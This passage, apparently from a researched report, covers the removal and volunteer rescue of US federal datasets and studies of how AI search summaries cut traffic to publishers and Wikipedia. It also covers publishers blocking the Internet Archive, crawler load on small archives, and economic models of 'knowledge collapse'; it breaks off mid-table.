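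Marcum, who examined federal data losses in *The Integrity of Public Access to Federal Data* (2026), estimated that agencies had removed 3,000 to 4,000 datasets from public access, according to the Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions*. Volunteers had captured some of these, and nobody knew what had happened to others.

A team called dataindex.us tracks only data that the government will no longer collect or produce. It explains its rules in the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?*. The team leaves out anything the government has since restored, which includes most of what agencies took down after the first executive orders, and requires primary evidence, such as an agency notice, for each case. *True impact of data removals by policy domain* (Nielsen Garcia, 2026) analysed a later version of the team's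 tracker and separated datasets that had ended from those that had lost only some questions or fields.

| Source of the count | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Media, January 2025 | 2,290 | Net fall in Data.gov entries |
| Marcum, April 2026 | 3,000–4,000 | Datasets removed from public access |
| Federation of American Scientists, July 2026 | 28 | Data products ended |
| Nielsen Garcia, October 2026 | 38 | Datasets ended |
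| Nielsen Garcia, October 2026 | 337 | Datasets that continue without some questions or fields |

The administration has explained most of the 337 partial removals. In 249 of them, or 74%, an agency dropped a question about gender, mostly to comply with Executive Order 14168, whose title promises to restore "biological truth to the Federal Government". Other explanations sound more routine. The Agriculture Department called its food security survey "redundant" and ended a survey of mink farms as no longer necessary. Agencies retire surveys under every president, and the mink industry had been shrinking for years. But Covid-19 had spread between mink and people on these farms, so the dataindex.us team thinks the survey was worth keeping.

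According to the Federation of American Scientists' *In Remembrance of Dearly Departed Federal Datasets*, data that might reflect poorly on the administration's policies seem especially likely to be removed. The gender removals are explicit policy, but for most other cases the motive is an inference. Marcum thinks most of the cuts were probably legal. The dataindex.us team notes that agencies must consult the public before they change a survey but generally not before they end one.

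### How Americans copied the data

Libraries and research groups have copied US federal websites around every presidential election since 2004 for the End of Term Web Archive. *End of Term 2024 Dataset* (Alam and Phillips, 2026) reports that six organisations collected pages for the 2024 archive from September 2024 to April 2025. They gathered 2.29 petabytes of compressed files, or about 2,300 terabytes. Archive Team, a loose group of volunteers, contributed more than any other partner, according to the End of Term Web Archive. Because the crawl follows the election calendar, it began four months before the inauguration, when nobody knew which pages would be removed.

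Harvard's Library Innovation Lab also started early, copying 311,000 datasets listed on Data.gov between November 2024 and January 2025, according to its *Public Data Project*. The copies take up almost 18 terabytes, and the lab added a search page in October 2025. Marcum thinks that even the 500,000 datasets now on Data.gov may be only a tenth of what agencies hold, some of it still on paper.

The Data Rescue Project began in 2025, after health data went offline and alarmed researchers wrote to their university librarians. Volunteers each claim a dataset from a shared list, download the files and save the web pages that explain them. They then write a description and deposit everything in DataLumos, a public repository at the University of Michigan. In its first year the project saved more than 2,500 datasets from over 90 agencies, according to the Data Rescue Project's *A Year in Data Rescue*.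 By late April 2026 the total had passed 3,000 items, according to beSpacific's *The race to save US government datasets before they’re deleted*.

The descriptions matter because a table with columns labelled V1 to V40 is useless to someone who doesn't know what the columns measure. The Data Rescue Project also asks volunteers to review one another's submissions for accuracy, though *DRP Volunteer Resources*, on its wiki, lists the guide to this work as still in development. Reviewers can compare a copy with the original only while the agency keeps the original online.

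University libraries also help preserve US federal data. MIT Libraries' *Overview for USA federal data* gives researchers a checklist for finding out whether anyone has backed up the data they use. Staff at Cambridge University Library held a data rescue event in the autumn of 2026, which their colleague Cook (2026) describes in *Preserving At-Risk US Federal Data at the University of Cambridge*. Several datasets on the event's list had already disappeared from the agencies' sites, so participants looked for them in web archives and on other mirrors, and deposited what they found in DataLumos.

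The work was still going on in late November 2026. Democrats had just done better than expected in the midterm elections, but the executive branch, which produces nearly all federal data, had not changed hands. Narlock (2026) wrote in *Showing up for Public Data* that the data therefore remained under threat.

### What a copied file leaves out

Of the 38 datasets that Nielsen Garcia classified as ended, 22 were recurring surveys or series whose earlier results are still available. Start dates are available for 21 of the 22, and 13 of these had run for at least 20 years. A long series is valuable because each new round can be compared with the old ones. Volunteers can copy all the earlier results, but they can't archive new rounds if nobody collects them.

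Some information was lost before anyone copied it. The Bureau of Prisons stopped reporting inmates' gender identity overnight. Nobody had archived the report, so the dataindex.us team can't compare the figures from before and after the change. The team behind a survey of violence against children lost their jobs after the pilot, and the government never published the results. Outsiders can't recreate a database of misconduct by federal police officers because the agencies hold the records.

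Databases are hard to save even while they are online. A crawler that follows links will usually miss records that appear only when a visitor fills in a search form. According to the University of Edinburgh's *US Government Data*, copies also tend to lose the history of earlier changes, and nobody can add new records without large government investment. For example, a court ordered the Centers for Disease Control to put its index of social vulnerability back online, but the agency no longer updates it. Even a perfect copy of the index would become outdated.

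Outsiders have had more success in rebuilding tools. By early May 2026 two groups had opened HIFLD Next, a replacement for a federal portal of infrastructure maps that emergency planners had relied on. They built it partly from data that volunteers had saved, according to *Data Rescue as a Social Movement* (Kellam, 2026). Climate Central, a nonprofit, hired the government researcher behind a series on billion-dollar weather disasters and rebuilt the series. Both projects had public data to work from and enough money for upkeep.

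### When volunteers tire

Some members of the Data Rescue Project have spent up to 40 hours a week on the project (Price, 2026, *Things Were Going Dark Left and Right*). Lynda Kellam, who directs it, says that most members do this work alongside their regular jobs and that this is hard to sustain. The project's leaders met in January 2026 and concluded that it could not keep relying on the spreadsheets and manual coordination of its first year. They planned rules that would let the project grow responsibly or close (Data Rescue Project, 2026). By August, donors were paying for a volunteer coordinator.

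In 2017 volunteers copied environmental and climate data that they expected the first Trump administration to delete, but much of it stayed online. Kellam said in *Lynda Kellam on the Data Rescue Project* that this had left her circle with "a little bit of a wait-and-see attitude" in October 2024. The earlier effort gave the organisers contacts and experience, but it also seems to have made them slower to act. The End of Term crawl's schedule is useful partly because it doesn't depend on anyone being alarmed.

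If volunteers stop, existing copies stay online as long as someone pays the host, as Terminus2049's did after its last update. But no one saves new material or fixes broken links and wrong descriptions. DataLumos was asking for donations in November 2026.

### The same keepers in three cases

An American host protects Chinese and Russian records well because neither government can raid it, but it protects American records much less. The Cambridge volunteers worked in England, but the copies Cook describes went to Michigan, so the event added datasets but no host outside the United States. The Internet Archive, a partner in both RIMA and the End of Term crawl, is American, as are GitHub, YouTube, PEN America and Bard. Projects that all depend on the goodwill of one country's courts and donors can fail together. Kellam warns that even the major institutions are politically, legally and financially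 vulnerable, and argues against relying on any one of them.

The projects also differ in how much they can reveal. American volunteers can publish their names, their methods and a catalogue of what they have saved, so other people can check the work and avoid repeating it. Johnson can publish his catalogue but not most of his colleagues' names. In Russia, cataloguing papers for Memorial can now lead to prison.

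### Whether AI systems use the copies

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether AI intermediaries cite rescued copies, but AI developers could easily train on those copies. The End of Term files have no restrictions on use, and their extracted plain text takes up 7.27 terabytes, about 0.3% of the size of the full captures. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that helped collect the files, is also a standard source of training data for language models, so some rescued federal pages are probably in training data already.

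Saved records may still be hard to find through a chatbot. Someone who asks about a federal health survey will probably get an answer from the agency's current page, which search engines index well. If the agency has dropped a question from the survey, the answer may not mention that the question ever existed, even though the DataLumos archive has a complete earlier version.

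## How AI answers cost sources their visitors and lead publishers to block archives

Libraries and volunteers can give rescued data away because readers don't pay for their work, but most newspapers need income from their readers. A visitor to a news site sees advertisements, may subscribe, and may come back the next day without going through Google. When an AI intermediary answers the reader's question first, the newspaper still pays the reporter but loses the visit. Some publishers have responded by blocking AI companies' crawlers, and some have also blocked the Internet Archive because they fear AI companies would take the articles from there instead.

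### An experiment that hid the summaries

Early studies of AI Overviews compared searches that showed a summary with searches that did not. That comparison can mislead because Google tends to show summaries for quick questions that would have led to few clicks anyway. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided the problem by randomly choosing who saw the summaries.

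They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and had them install a Chrome extension on their desktop computers. For 374 of them, the extension removed any AI Overview from Google's results page and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Each person took part for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026. More than 95% in each group either noticed no change or weren't sure.

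PPC Land describes the June revision, whose figures differ slightly from those in the April draft. In the revision, Google had an AI Overview to show on about 41% of 68,089 searches. On those searches, people who saw the Overview clicked through to outside websites 0.37 times per search, compared with 0.62 times for those for whom it was hidden, a 39.8% reduction. The Overview also raised the share of searches that ended without such a click from 54% to 73%. On the other 59% of searches, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

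Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 87% of them. But Google chose those positions, so the difference between positions may partly reflect the kinds of question that get an Overview at the top.

AI Overviews send few visitors to the sources they cite. Agarwal and Sen write in a summary for the University of Chicago's ProMarket that links inside the Overviews drew about 8% of clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults and found that users clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to AI Overviews.

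In a survey at the end, people who saw the Overviews gave Google almost the same ratings as the other group for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. A five-point scale may miss small benefits, such as saving a few seconds per search, but a large improvement should have shown up in the ratings.

The 39.8% applies only to searches with an Overview. Across all searches, the loss was about 0.41 × 0.25, or 0.10 clicks per search. The group that saw Google as usual averaged 0.53 clicks per search, so it would have averaged about 0.63 without Overviews. On these figures, AI Overviews removed roughly 16% of the clicks Google would otherwise have sent to outside websites.

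That share rises as Google shows more summaries. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports that the analytics company Similarweb found them on about 43% of queries in July 2026, up from about 15%. Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* gives a much higher figure, 78.3% for September. That figure is based on result pages that the marketing firm Ahrefs collected for search terms without brand names, so it doesn't show how often real users see a summary.

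Agarwal and Sen sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page, for every query. Those who stuck with it made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 on ordinary Google. Many others uninstalled the extension or found a way around it. Those who stayed probably minded AI Mode least, so the comparison is only suggestive. The experiment also included no phone users.

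### Two estimates for Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a good place to look for the same effect because it publishes traffic figures for every article. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English articles with the same articles in other languages. American readers got AI Overviews in spring 2024, before most of the rest of the world, so any traffic that English articles then lost beyond the losses in other languages is the estimated effect of the Overviews.

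The February 2026 draft put the loss at about 15%, measured against Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. The October version puts it at 5.45% against German and 4.82% against French. It counts only visits from search engines, where the draft counted all page views, and it covers about half a million articles instead of 52,262 popular ones. It also compares percentage changes, while the draft compared numbers of views.

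The switch to percentages probably matters a great deal. The draft's own averages show why:

| | Daily views before | Daily views after | Views lost | Percentage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average English article | 1,458 | 1,216 | 242 | 17% |
| Average article in the other four languages | 153 | 133 | 21 | 14% |

English articles lost about 221 more views a day than articles in the other four languages, a difference equal to 15% of 1,458. But the other articles had far fewer views to lose. Traffic was falling in all five languages, and in percentage terms the English articles did only about 4% worse. The draft's method attributed nearly all of the English loss to AI Overviews.

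The October estimate is more believable but still uncertain. English traffic had drifted a little relative to German and French even before the launch. The result holds as long as later drift was no more than 40% of the largest earlier change for German and 35% for French. A comparison with Japanese over a shorter period gives a fall of 16.53%, which the paper treats only as support for the direction of the effect.

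A 5% fall is compatible with the experiment's 40% because the two studies covered different searches. Agarwal and Sen measured clicks on searches where an Overview appeared. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan averaged over all search visits to English Wikipedia, including visits from outside the United States and from searches without an Overview. Suppose 40% of the searches leading to English Wikipedia were American, 30% of those showed an Overview, and Overviews cut clicks on those searches by 40%. The total fall would be 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 4.8%.

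The 5% drop means English Wikipedia lost an estimated 100 million or so search visits a month. The total loss could be larger, because people who arrive from Google often go on to read other articles.

### Google's case, and Reddit

Google disputes that the web as a whole is losing visitors. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that Google was sending slightly more clicks from people who did not immediately return to the results page. In her view, summaries lead people to search more, and visitors are moving from some sites to others, especially forums, videos and podcasts. Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop* reports that she has more recently argued that AI mostly removes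 "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, takes one fact and leaves.

Some of this could be true alongside the experiment's results. If people search more, Google can send as many clicks in total even if each search sends fewer. But Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how often their two groups searched. They also tested the claim about bounce clicks and found that people who saw Overviews were just as likely to leave a site within ten seconds or press the back button, and stayed no longer. The two-week experiment was too short to rule out a slow change in habits. Google could settle much of the dispute with its own data, but Reid's post gave no figures. In July 2026 Nick Fox, another senior Google executive, said AI features in Search were sending websites billions of clicks a week, but he gave no figure to compare that with.

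The best evidence for Google's side comes from the discussion site Reddit. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in its ordinary results but bars them from AI Overviews, so *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) uses them as a comparison group. The paper tracks daily comments in 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025. After AI Overviews spread beyond the United States in August 2024, comments in ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

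The gain was more than twice as large in communities built around opinions and personal experience as in those built around facts. A reader can get the capital of France from a summary, but someone who wants to know what living in Paris is like may still open the discussion. When Google introduced AI Mode, which lets users ask follow-up questions, most of the extra gain for experience-based communities disappeared.

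The study measured comments rather than visits, and its method attributes to AI Overviews anything else that helped ordinary communities more than adult ones after August 2024. Still, the result fits Reid's remark that forums were benefiting. It is less reassuring for the local newspaper with the bridge story, because a summary can fully answer a reader who wants to know whether an engineer warned about the cracks.

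### What publishers counted

Publishers see the combined effect of AI Overviews, chatbots, changes in Google's ranking and other factors on their traffic. The most widely used figures come from Chartbeat, which measures readership for news sites.

| Source | Period | What Chartbeat measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Engine Roundtable | Up to August 2025 | Google's share of traffic to 565 US and UK news sites, including Google Discover | Stable |
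| University of Oxford | November 2024 to November 2025 | Visits from Google Search to over 2,500 news sites | Down 33% |
| Chartbeat | December 2024 to December 2025 | Page views from Google Search | Down 34% |
| Abu-Fadel | July 2025 to July 2026 | Visits from Google Search to hundreds of publishers | Down 40% |

The first row seems to contradict the others, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) gives a reason. The row's figure includes traffic from Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones, which can hide a fall in search traffic. Discover traffic fell more slowly than search traffic in the two later counts that report both, University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* and Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated*.

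Publishers' Google Search referrals fell 40% in the latest year, twice as steep a fall as the year before, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*. A fall of about 20% followed by one of 40% leaves about 48% of the original traffic, so these publishers lost about half their Google Search visits in two years.

Small publishers lost the largest share of their search traffic. Over two years, visits from search engines fell 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, 47% at medium-sized sites and 22% at large ones, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Chartbeat's staff found that ChatGPT and similar tools were not yet making up for the loss.

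Total readership fell much less than search traffic. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that direct visits grew, as did clicks between pages of the same site. *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that search supplied 12% of those publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier, but overall traffic held steady. Big newspapers have apps, newsletters and loyal readers to fall back on. A local newspaper that people mostly find through Google has less protection and is more likely to be the only outlet that looked at the inspection file.

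AI Overviews cannot account for all of this. The experiment implies that clicks in early 2026 were about 16% lower than they would have been without Overviews, while Chartbeat's publishers lost 40% in a single year. Google also does not show Overviews for breaking news. Chatbots, AI Mode and changes in ranking may explain part of the rest, but nobody has separated their effects.

It's harder still to trace a particular loss of income to AI. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that the music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for a 70% loss of advertising revenue, and that the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. Those are severe cases; a survey of premium publishers found a median fall of 10% in Google referrals over eight weeks in mid-2025. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between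 April 2022 and April 2025. Two of those three years came before AI Overviews launched, so something else must have started the decline. In autumn 2026, Ziff Davis, which owns several technology and games sites, reported a fall of about 37% in unpaid Google referrals (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

### People who write for nothing

Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites depend on volunteers rather than paid reporters, and some of those volunteers start out as readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that a larger audience gives Wikipedia's contributors more reason to write and maintain articles. Losing readers could therefore lead to worse articles, which would give AI systems worse material to summarise. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not measure whether this has happened.

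The clearest loss of contributors is on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by del Rio-Chanona and others that the number of questions fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. That loss came from a chatbot rather than search summaries. Stack Overflow may also be unusually easy to replace, because programmers' questions often have short answers that they can test immediately.

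Reddit again looks different. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared monthly posts in 26 communities where people ask for information with posts in 90 hobby communities of similar size. The study repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found "effects" as large as those other researchers had blamed on ChatGPT. The two kinds of community had been drifting apart for years. The largest apparent loss, an 18% fall in posts to communities for idle curiosity, matched the earlier trend. This is a good reason to be careful with before-and-after figures for any site, including Stack Overflow.

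### Charging AI companies

Publishers that can't recover lost visits can try to charge for their text, and some large ones have sold licences to AI companies. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that the Journal reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Agarwal and Sen expect such deals to favour publishers with bargaining power. A licence payment also doesn't bring in new subscribers or returning readers, as a visit can. And a publisher that depends on payments from Google can't easily oppose the company.

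Small publishers can instead charge AI companies automatically. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than 20% of websites, announced in July 2025 that its customers could charge AI companies each time a crawler fetched a page. A year later it called that model insufficient and proposed paying publishers when their content appears in an answer, as PPC Land reports. More than half of the crawling by bots that Cloudflare considers legitimate refetches pages that have not changed since the last visit, so a fee per crawl is a poor measure of how useful a page is. Cloudflare named two partners for the new model, the search company Ceramic.ai and the AI search company You.com, but gave no prices. The partners do not include Google, whose summaries caused the losses in the experiment.

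Payment by citation is closer to what publishers want, but it works poorly for the sources that most need the money. An investigation into one bridge may answer a handful of questions a year, and a fee of a few cents each time would not pay for the reporting. An intermediary that pays per citation could also save money by citing fewer sources, unless its contract prevents it.

A publisher can only charge for text that AI companies can't take for free, so payment schemes come with blocks. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default settings for websites newly joining its network have blocked two kinds of crawler on pages with advertisements: those that collect training data and those that act for AI agents. The settings still allow search crawlers. A web archive's crawler doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, because it copies whole pages as a training crawler does, but it does so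 to let people read them later.

### Publishers shut out the Wayback Machine

A publisher trying to sell its back catalogue has a reason to worry about the Internet Archive, which offers many of the same articles free. Robert Hahn, the Guardian's head of business affairs and licensing, explained this to Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, in January 2026. He thought AI companies looking for ready-made collections of text would see the Archive's programming interface, which lets software request copies in bulk, as an obvious source. The Guardian removed itself from that interface and had its article pages filtered out of the Wayback Machine's main lookup page, but left its home pages and topic pages there.

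The New York Times went further and began blocking the Internet Archive's crawlers at its servers. It also disallowed one of them in its robots.txt file at the end of 2025. The Times told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine gave AI companies and others unrestricted access to its articles without permission. Reddit had announced limits on the Archive in August 2025, and the Financial Times blocks both the Archive and AI companies from its paywalled articles.

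Three counts of these blocks measure different things. Nieman Lab checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites for its January article and found that 241, in nine countries, disallowed at least one of four crawlers associated with the Internet Archive. In April 2026 Wired reported that Originality AI, which makes software to detect AI-written text, had counted 23 major news sites that blocked one particular crawler. By May 2026 more than 340 local news outlets in the United States were restricting the Archive.

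The count of 23 is lower than the 241 because it covers only prominent sites and one crawler, so it doesn't mean that anyone lifted a block between January and April. The 340 covers only local outlets in one country, and it can't be added to the 241 because many newspapers are probably in both. Blocking is increasing, but these counts don't show how fast.

The counts of 241 and 340 also exceed the number of separate decisions to block archives. Nieman Lab found that 87% of its 241 sites, or about 210, belonged to USA Today Co., the largest American newspaper chain. One company's policy therefore accounts for most of that count, and the company could reverse those blocks by changing its policy. The newspapers may employ separate reporters, but their owner can remove all of them from the archive together.

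Robots.txt is only a request, so Nieman Lab's count also gives little indication of how many articles are missing. The New York Times refuses the crawler at the server, which does keep it out. Removing existing copies from public view damages the record most, because it also affects articles that readers could previously check.

Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, replied in a February 2026 Techdirt article that the publishers' concerns were understandable but unfounded. He wrote that the Wayback Machine is meant for human readers and that its staff limit the rate of requests, filter traffic and respond to new scraping patterns. Brewster Kahle, the Archive's founder, told Nieman Lab that if publishers limit libraries, the public will have less access to the historical record.

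The evidence that AI companies take news articles through the Archive is thin. The Guardian told Nieman Lab that it had not documented a case involving its own pages. Two incidents show that the worry has some basis:

- In 2023 the Washington Post analysed C4, a collection of web text that Google had used to train a language model, and found that the Wayback Machine's address ranked 187th among about 15 million sites in it. C4's text came from Common Crawl, which has its own crawler, so AI companies had not necessarily collected it from the Archive themselves.
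- In May 2023 the Archive briefly went offline after 64 machines rented from Amazon sent it tens of thousands of requests per second. They were after text from scanned public-domain books, not news articles.

Archived pages have ended up in training data, and someone has tried to copy part of the Archive in bulk. Neither incident is evidence that an AI company has used the Wayback Machine to get around a newspaper's block. Graham's safeguards may have prevented this, or publishers may have no way to detect it. The Archive could help outsiders judge which explanation is more likely by publishing figures on the bulk requests it refuses.

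Blocking the Archive probably does little to keep articles out of AI systems, because AI companies can license them, fetch them directly where they have permission, ignore robots.txt, or use copies made before the block. The harm to the public record is more certain. If the local newspaper blocks the Archive and later edits its bridge story or closes, readers may have no outside copy to consult. The chain's internal archive is no substitute, because the company can alter it, sell it or stop paying for it.

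Publishers could protect their licensing income with narrower measures. They could let the Archive copy articles but ask it to delay public access for a year or more, or to keep the copies out of its bulk interface while leaving them open to individual readers. The Guardian began by restricting the interface, but it also filtered the article pages that readers look up. A delay wouldn't suit every publisher, since some sell access to old articles, but it would preserve evidence of a page's original text.

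### Crawlers that overload small archives

AI crawlers can also overwhelm the websites of libraries and archives that want to keep their collections open. A popular page takes little computing to serve because the website keeps a ready-made copy. Crawlers also request pages that nobody has opened for years, and the server has to assemble each of those from its database. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that bots made up about 35% of its page views but 65% of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve. A small archive may run its whole catalogue on one server, and its search page can generate a nearly endless number of web addresses for a crawler to follow.

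Michael Weinberg of the GLAM-E Lab, which helps cultural institutions put their collections online, surveyed 43 institutions in 2025. Thirty-nine had seen a recent increase in traffic, and 27 of those blamed bots collecting AI training data. Some learned of the problem only when their sites went down. In a survey the same year by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, whose members store research papers, more than 90% of 66 respondents reported aggressive bots, usually more than once a week. Institutions with a bot problem were probably more likely to answer, and bots often disguise themselves, so neither survey shows how common the problem is or who is responsible.

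An archivist can defend an archive by blocking whole ranges of internet addresses, requiring visitors to log in, or making every browser pass a test before it loads a page. These defences keep the archive online, but each also turns away some researchers and probably the crawlers of other archives that would have made a second copy.

Some libraries have considered going further and forbidding AI use of their collections. Authors Alliance, an American nonprofit for writers who want their work widely read, has argued against this, with good reason. A ban in a library's terms of use would stop a historian from searching 10,000 old newspapers with a language model, while a company that ignores robots.txt would probably ignore the terms too. Large AI companies already have enormous collections of text, so a ban would do the most harm to universities, small developers and nonprofits that rely on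 libraries. It could also make AI systems rely even more on the sources that are easiest to get. If a chatbot's developers can't use the library's copy of the inspection file, the chatbot will answer from whatever rewrites of the story remain on the open web.

The argument is weaker where a library holds material in trust, such as private letters or recordings that a community lent on conditions. A donor who agreed to let scholars read a diary did not necessarily agree to its use in a commercial product. For most published material, though, a library can manage the load on its servers separately from deciding which uses to allow. It can limit each visitor's requests per minute and offer the whole collection as a single download, so that nobody has to crawl it page by page.

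## How AI answers narrow the range of claims people meet

Even if every archive and newspaper stays online, AI answers can narrow what people learn from them. Suppose most people who ask about a bridge closure read an AI summary that omits an engineer's warning in the inspection file. The file still exists, but fewer people have a reason to look for it.

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, named the extreme form of this effect "knowledge collapse", a progressive narrowing of the information people can reach and of what they think is worth seeking. If everyone decides that visiting an archive isn't worth the trouble, its contents are effectively lost.

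### Cheap samples with the tails cut off

Peterson, of the University of Poitiers in France, built a simulation to find out when this would happen. It represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve. The middle stands for what nearly everyone says about a subject, and the tails stand for rare facts and unusual views. Twenty-five people try to learn the shape of the curve by drawing samples from it. Each round has three steps:

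1. Each person buys a full-price sample, buys a discounted AI sample, or does nothing. A full-price sample can come from anywhere on the curve, like a day spent in an archive. An AI sample comes only from the middle, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average.
2. The program rebuilds "public knowledge", another curve, from the 100 most recent samples, and counts both kinds equally.
3. Each person earns a reward for moving public knowledge closer to the truth. Everyone then revises their estimate of what each kind of sample is worth.

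The rewards give the group a way to recover, because when everyone samples from AI, the tails go missing and a sample from them becomes more valuable. But people learn about these rewards only gradually. Also, every ten rounds a new generation arrives that takes the public curve for the whole truth and samples from it, without knowing to look for what the previous generation lost.

Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap.

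| Discount on AI samples | Distance from the truth after nine generations | Multiple of the no-discount distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 4.4 |

The multiples in the last column are ratios of the distances. Peterson's preprint gives 2.3 and 3.2 instead. Rounding could explain the first difference but not the second. The abstract of the journal version, *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025), repeats the 2.3. The distances are safer to quote.

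The cut at 0.75 standard deviations is severe. Only 55% of the probability on a normal curve lies that close to the average, and AI samples could never supply the rest. If AI samples cover a share c of the true curve and people use nothing else, the distance between public knowledge and the truth can be calculated as √(1 − √c), even before any generation passes. That distance is 0.51 for a cut at 0.75 standard deviations, but only 0.15 for a cut at two, where AI samples cover 95% of the curve. In Peterson's simulations, too, an AI system with such wide coverage does little harm.

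The damage in the simulation is also smaller when the discount is smaller, when people notice quickly that rare knowledge is valuable, and when there are no new generations. Without new generations, public knowledge loses at most what the AI samples leave out and then stops shrinking. With them, the losses compound, and it makes little difference whether a new generation arrives every three rounds or every twenty. So the collapse depends on people (or machines) who inherit a narrowed record and treat it as complete. Peterson points out that AI systems could produce the same effect much faster than human generations, for instance when a chatbot summarises an AI-written article based on an encyclopedia entry that someone edited with AI.

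Peterson describes the curve as a metaphor, so its distances don't predict anything about the real world. But the simulation shows that people who choose sensibly for themselves can still narrow what everyone knows.

### When accurate advice removes the reason to learn

In Peterson's simulation the AI samples do harm because they are narrow. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, found a similar outcome with accurate AI advice. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor needs both, and in diagnosing a patient she also adds a little to what medicine knows about the disease. She benefits from treating her patient well, but nearly all the benefit of her contribution to medicine goes to other people.

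Now suppose an AI agent gives her good advice about the patient. She has less reason to work the case out herself, and so she contributes less to medicine. Her patients may do better this year. But general knowledge also goes out of date, because new diseases and treatments keep appearing, and fewer people are renewing it. In the model, the accuracy of general knowledge, X, changes from one period to the next like this:

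1 / (next X) = 1 / (X + what people's effort adds) + drift,

where drift is how much the world changes in a period. Effort depends on X in turn, because details about one patient are of little use to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. When general knowledge falls, studying cases pays less, people study less, and general knowledge falls further.

Whether X falls all the way to zero depends on how strongly people respond to rewards. Suppose a 1% fall in the reward for effort makes people cut their effort by k%. When X is small, the reward is proportional to √X, so effort is proportional to X^(k/2). The effort needed to keep X steady is proportional to X², so X can fall to zero only if k is greater than 4.

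Suppose people's effort is just enough to maintain a small stock of knowledge, X. If X halves, maintaining the new level takes a quarter of the old effort. If k is 2, people still put in half their old effort, so knowledge recovers. If k is 5, they put in only about 18%, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

If k is below 4, better AI advice still lowers the stock of general knowledge, but it can't reduce it to zero. If k is above 4, the stock can get stuck at zero, and once the advice is accurate enough, it will always end up there.

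A k above 4 is a demanding condition, because it means that a 10% fall in the reward for learning would make people cut their effort by more than a third. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, objects that nobody has measured this number and that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues examined a version in which AI does produce some, and found that a low-knowledge trap can remain, though no longer at zero. The second objection is stronger for science, where AI helps design proteins, as their own introduction mentions. It is weaker for local news, since an AI system can't report on an inspection file that nobody has obtained.

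Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that each generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next generation. Real communities include older people who pass on what they know, and Robbins argues that including them would change the results on stability.

The two models lead to different remedies. Peterson wants AI systems to cover more of the curve and suggests public support for rare knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues show that deliberately making AI advice less accurate can preserve people's reason to learn. A summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The critique calls this remedy politically infeasible, which seems right, since a cap would be hard to defend to a patient who wanted the best available advice.

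But Acemoglu and colleagues also found that better sharing of what people learn always helps, however good the AI advice is. Open archives and well-kept public databases improve this sharing, and in Peterson's simulation they would also make it easier to sample the full range of knowledge.

### Counting the claims in AI answers

Peterson assumed that AI answers are narrow. To check this, researchers need a way to count how many different claims the answers contain. A simple tally misleads, because a claim that turns up once in a thousand answers would count as much as one that turns up every time. Ecologists face the same problem with a forest that has many species but is nearly all pine. They use Hill–Shannon diversity, which is the number of equally common species that would be as varied as the actual mix:

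diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p),

where p is each species' share of the total and Σ adds up the terms for all of them. For AI answers, each distinct claim is a species. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot why the county closed the bridge:

| Reason given | Evenly spread answers | Lopsided answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks | 25 | 85 |
| Cost of repairs | 25 | 5 |
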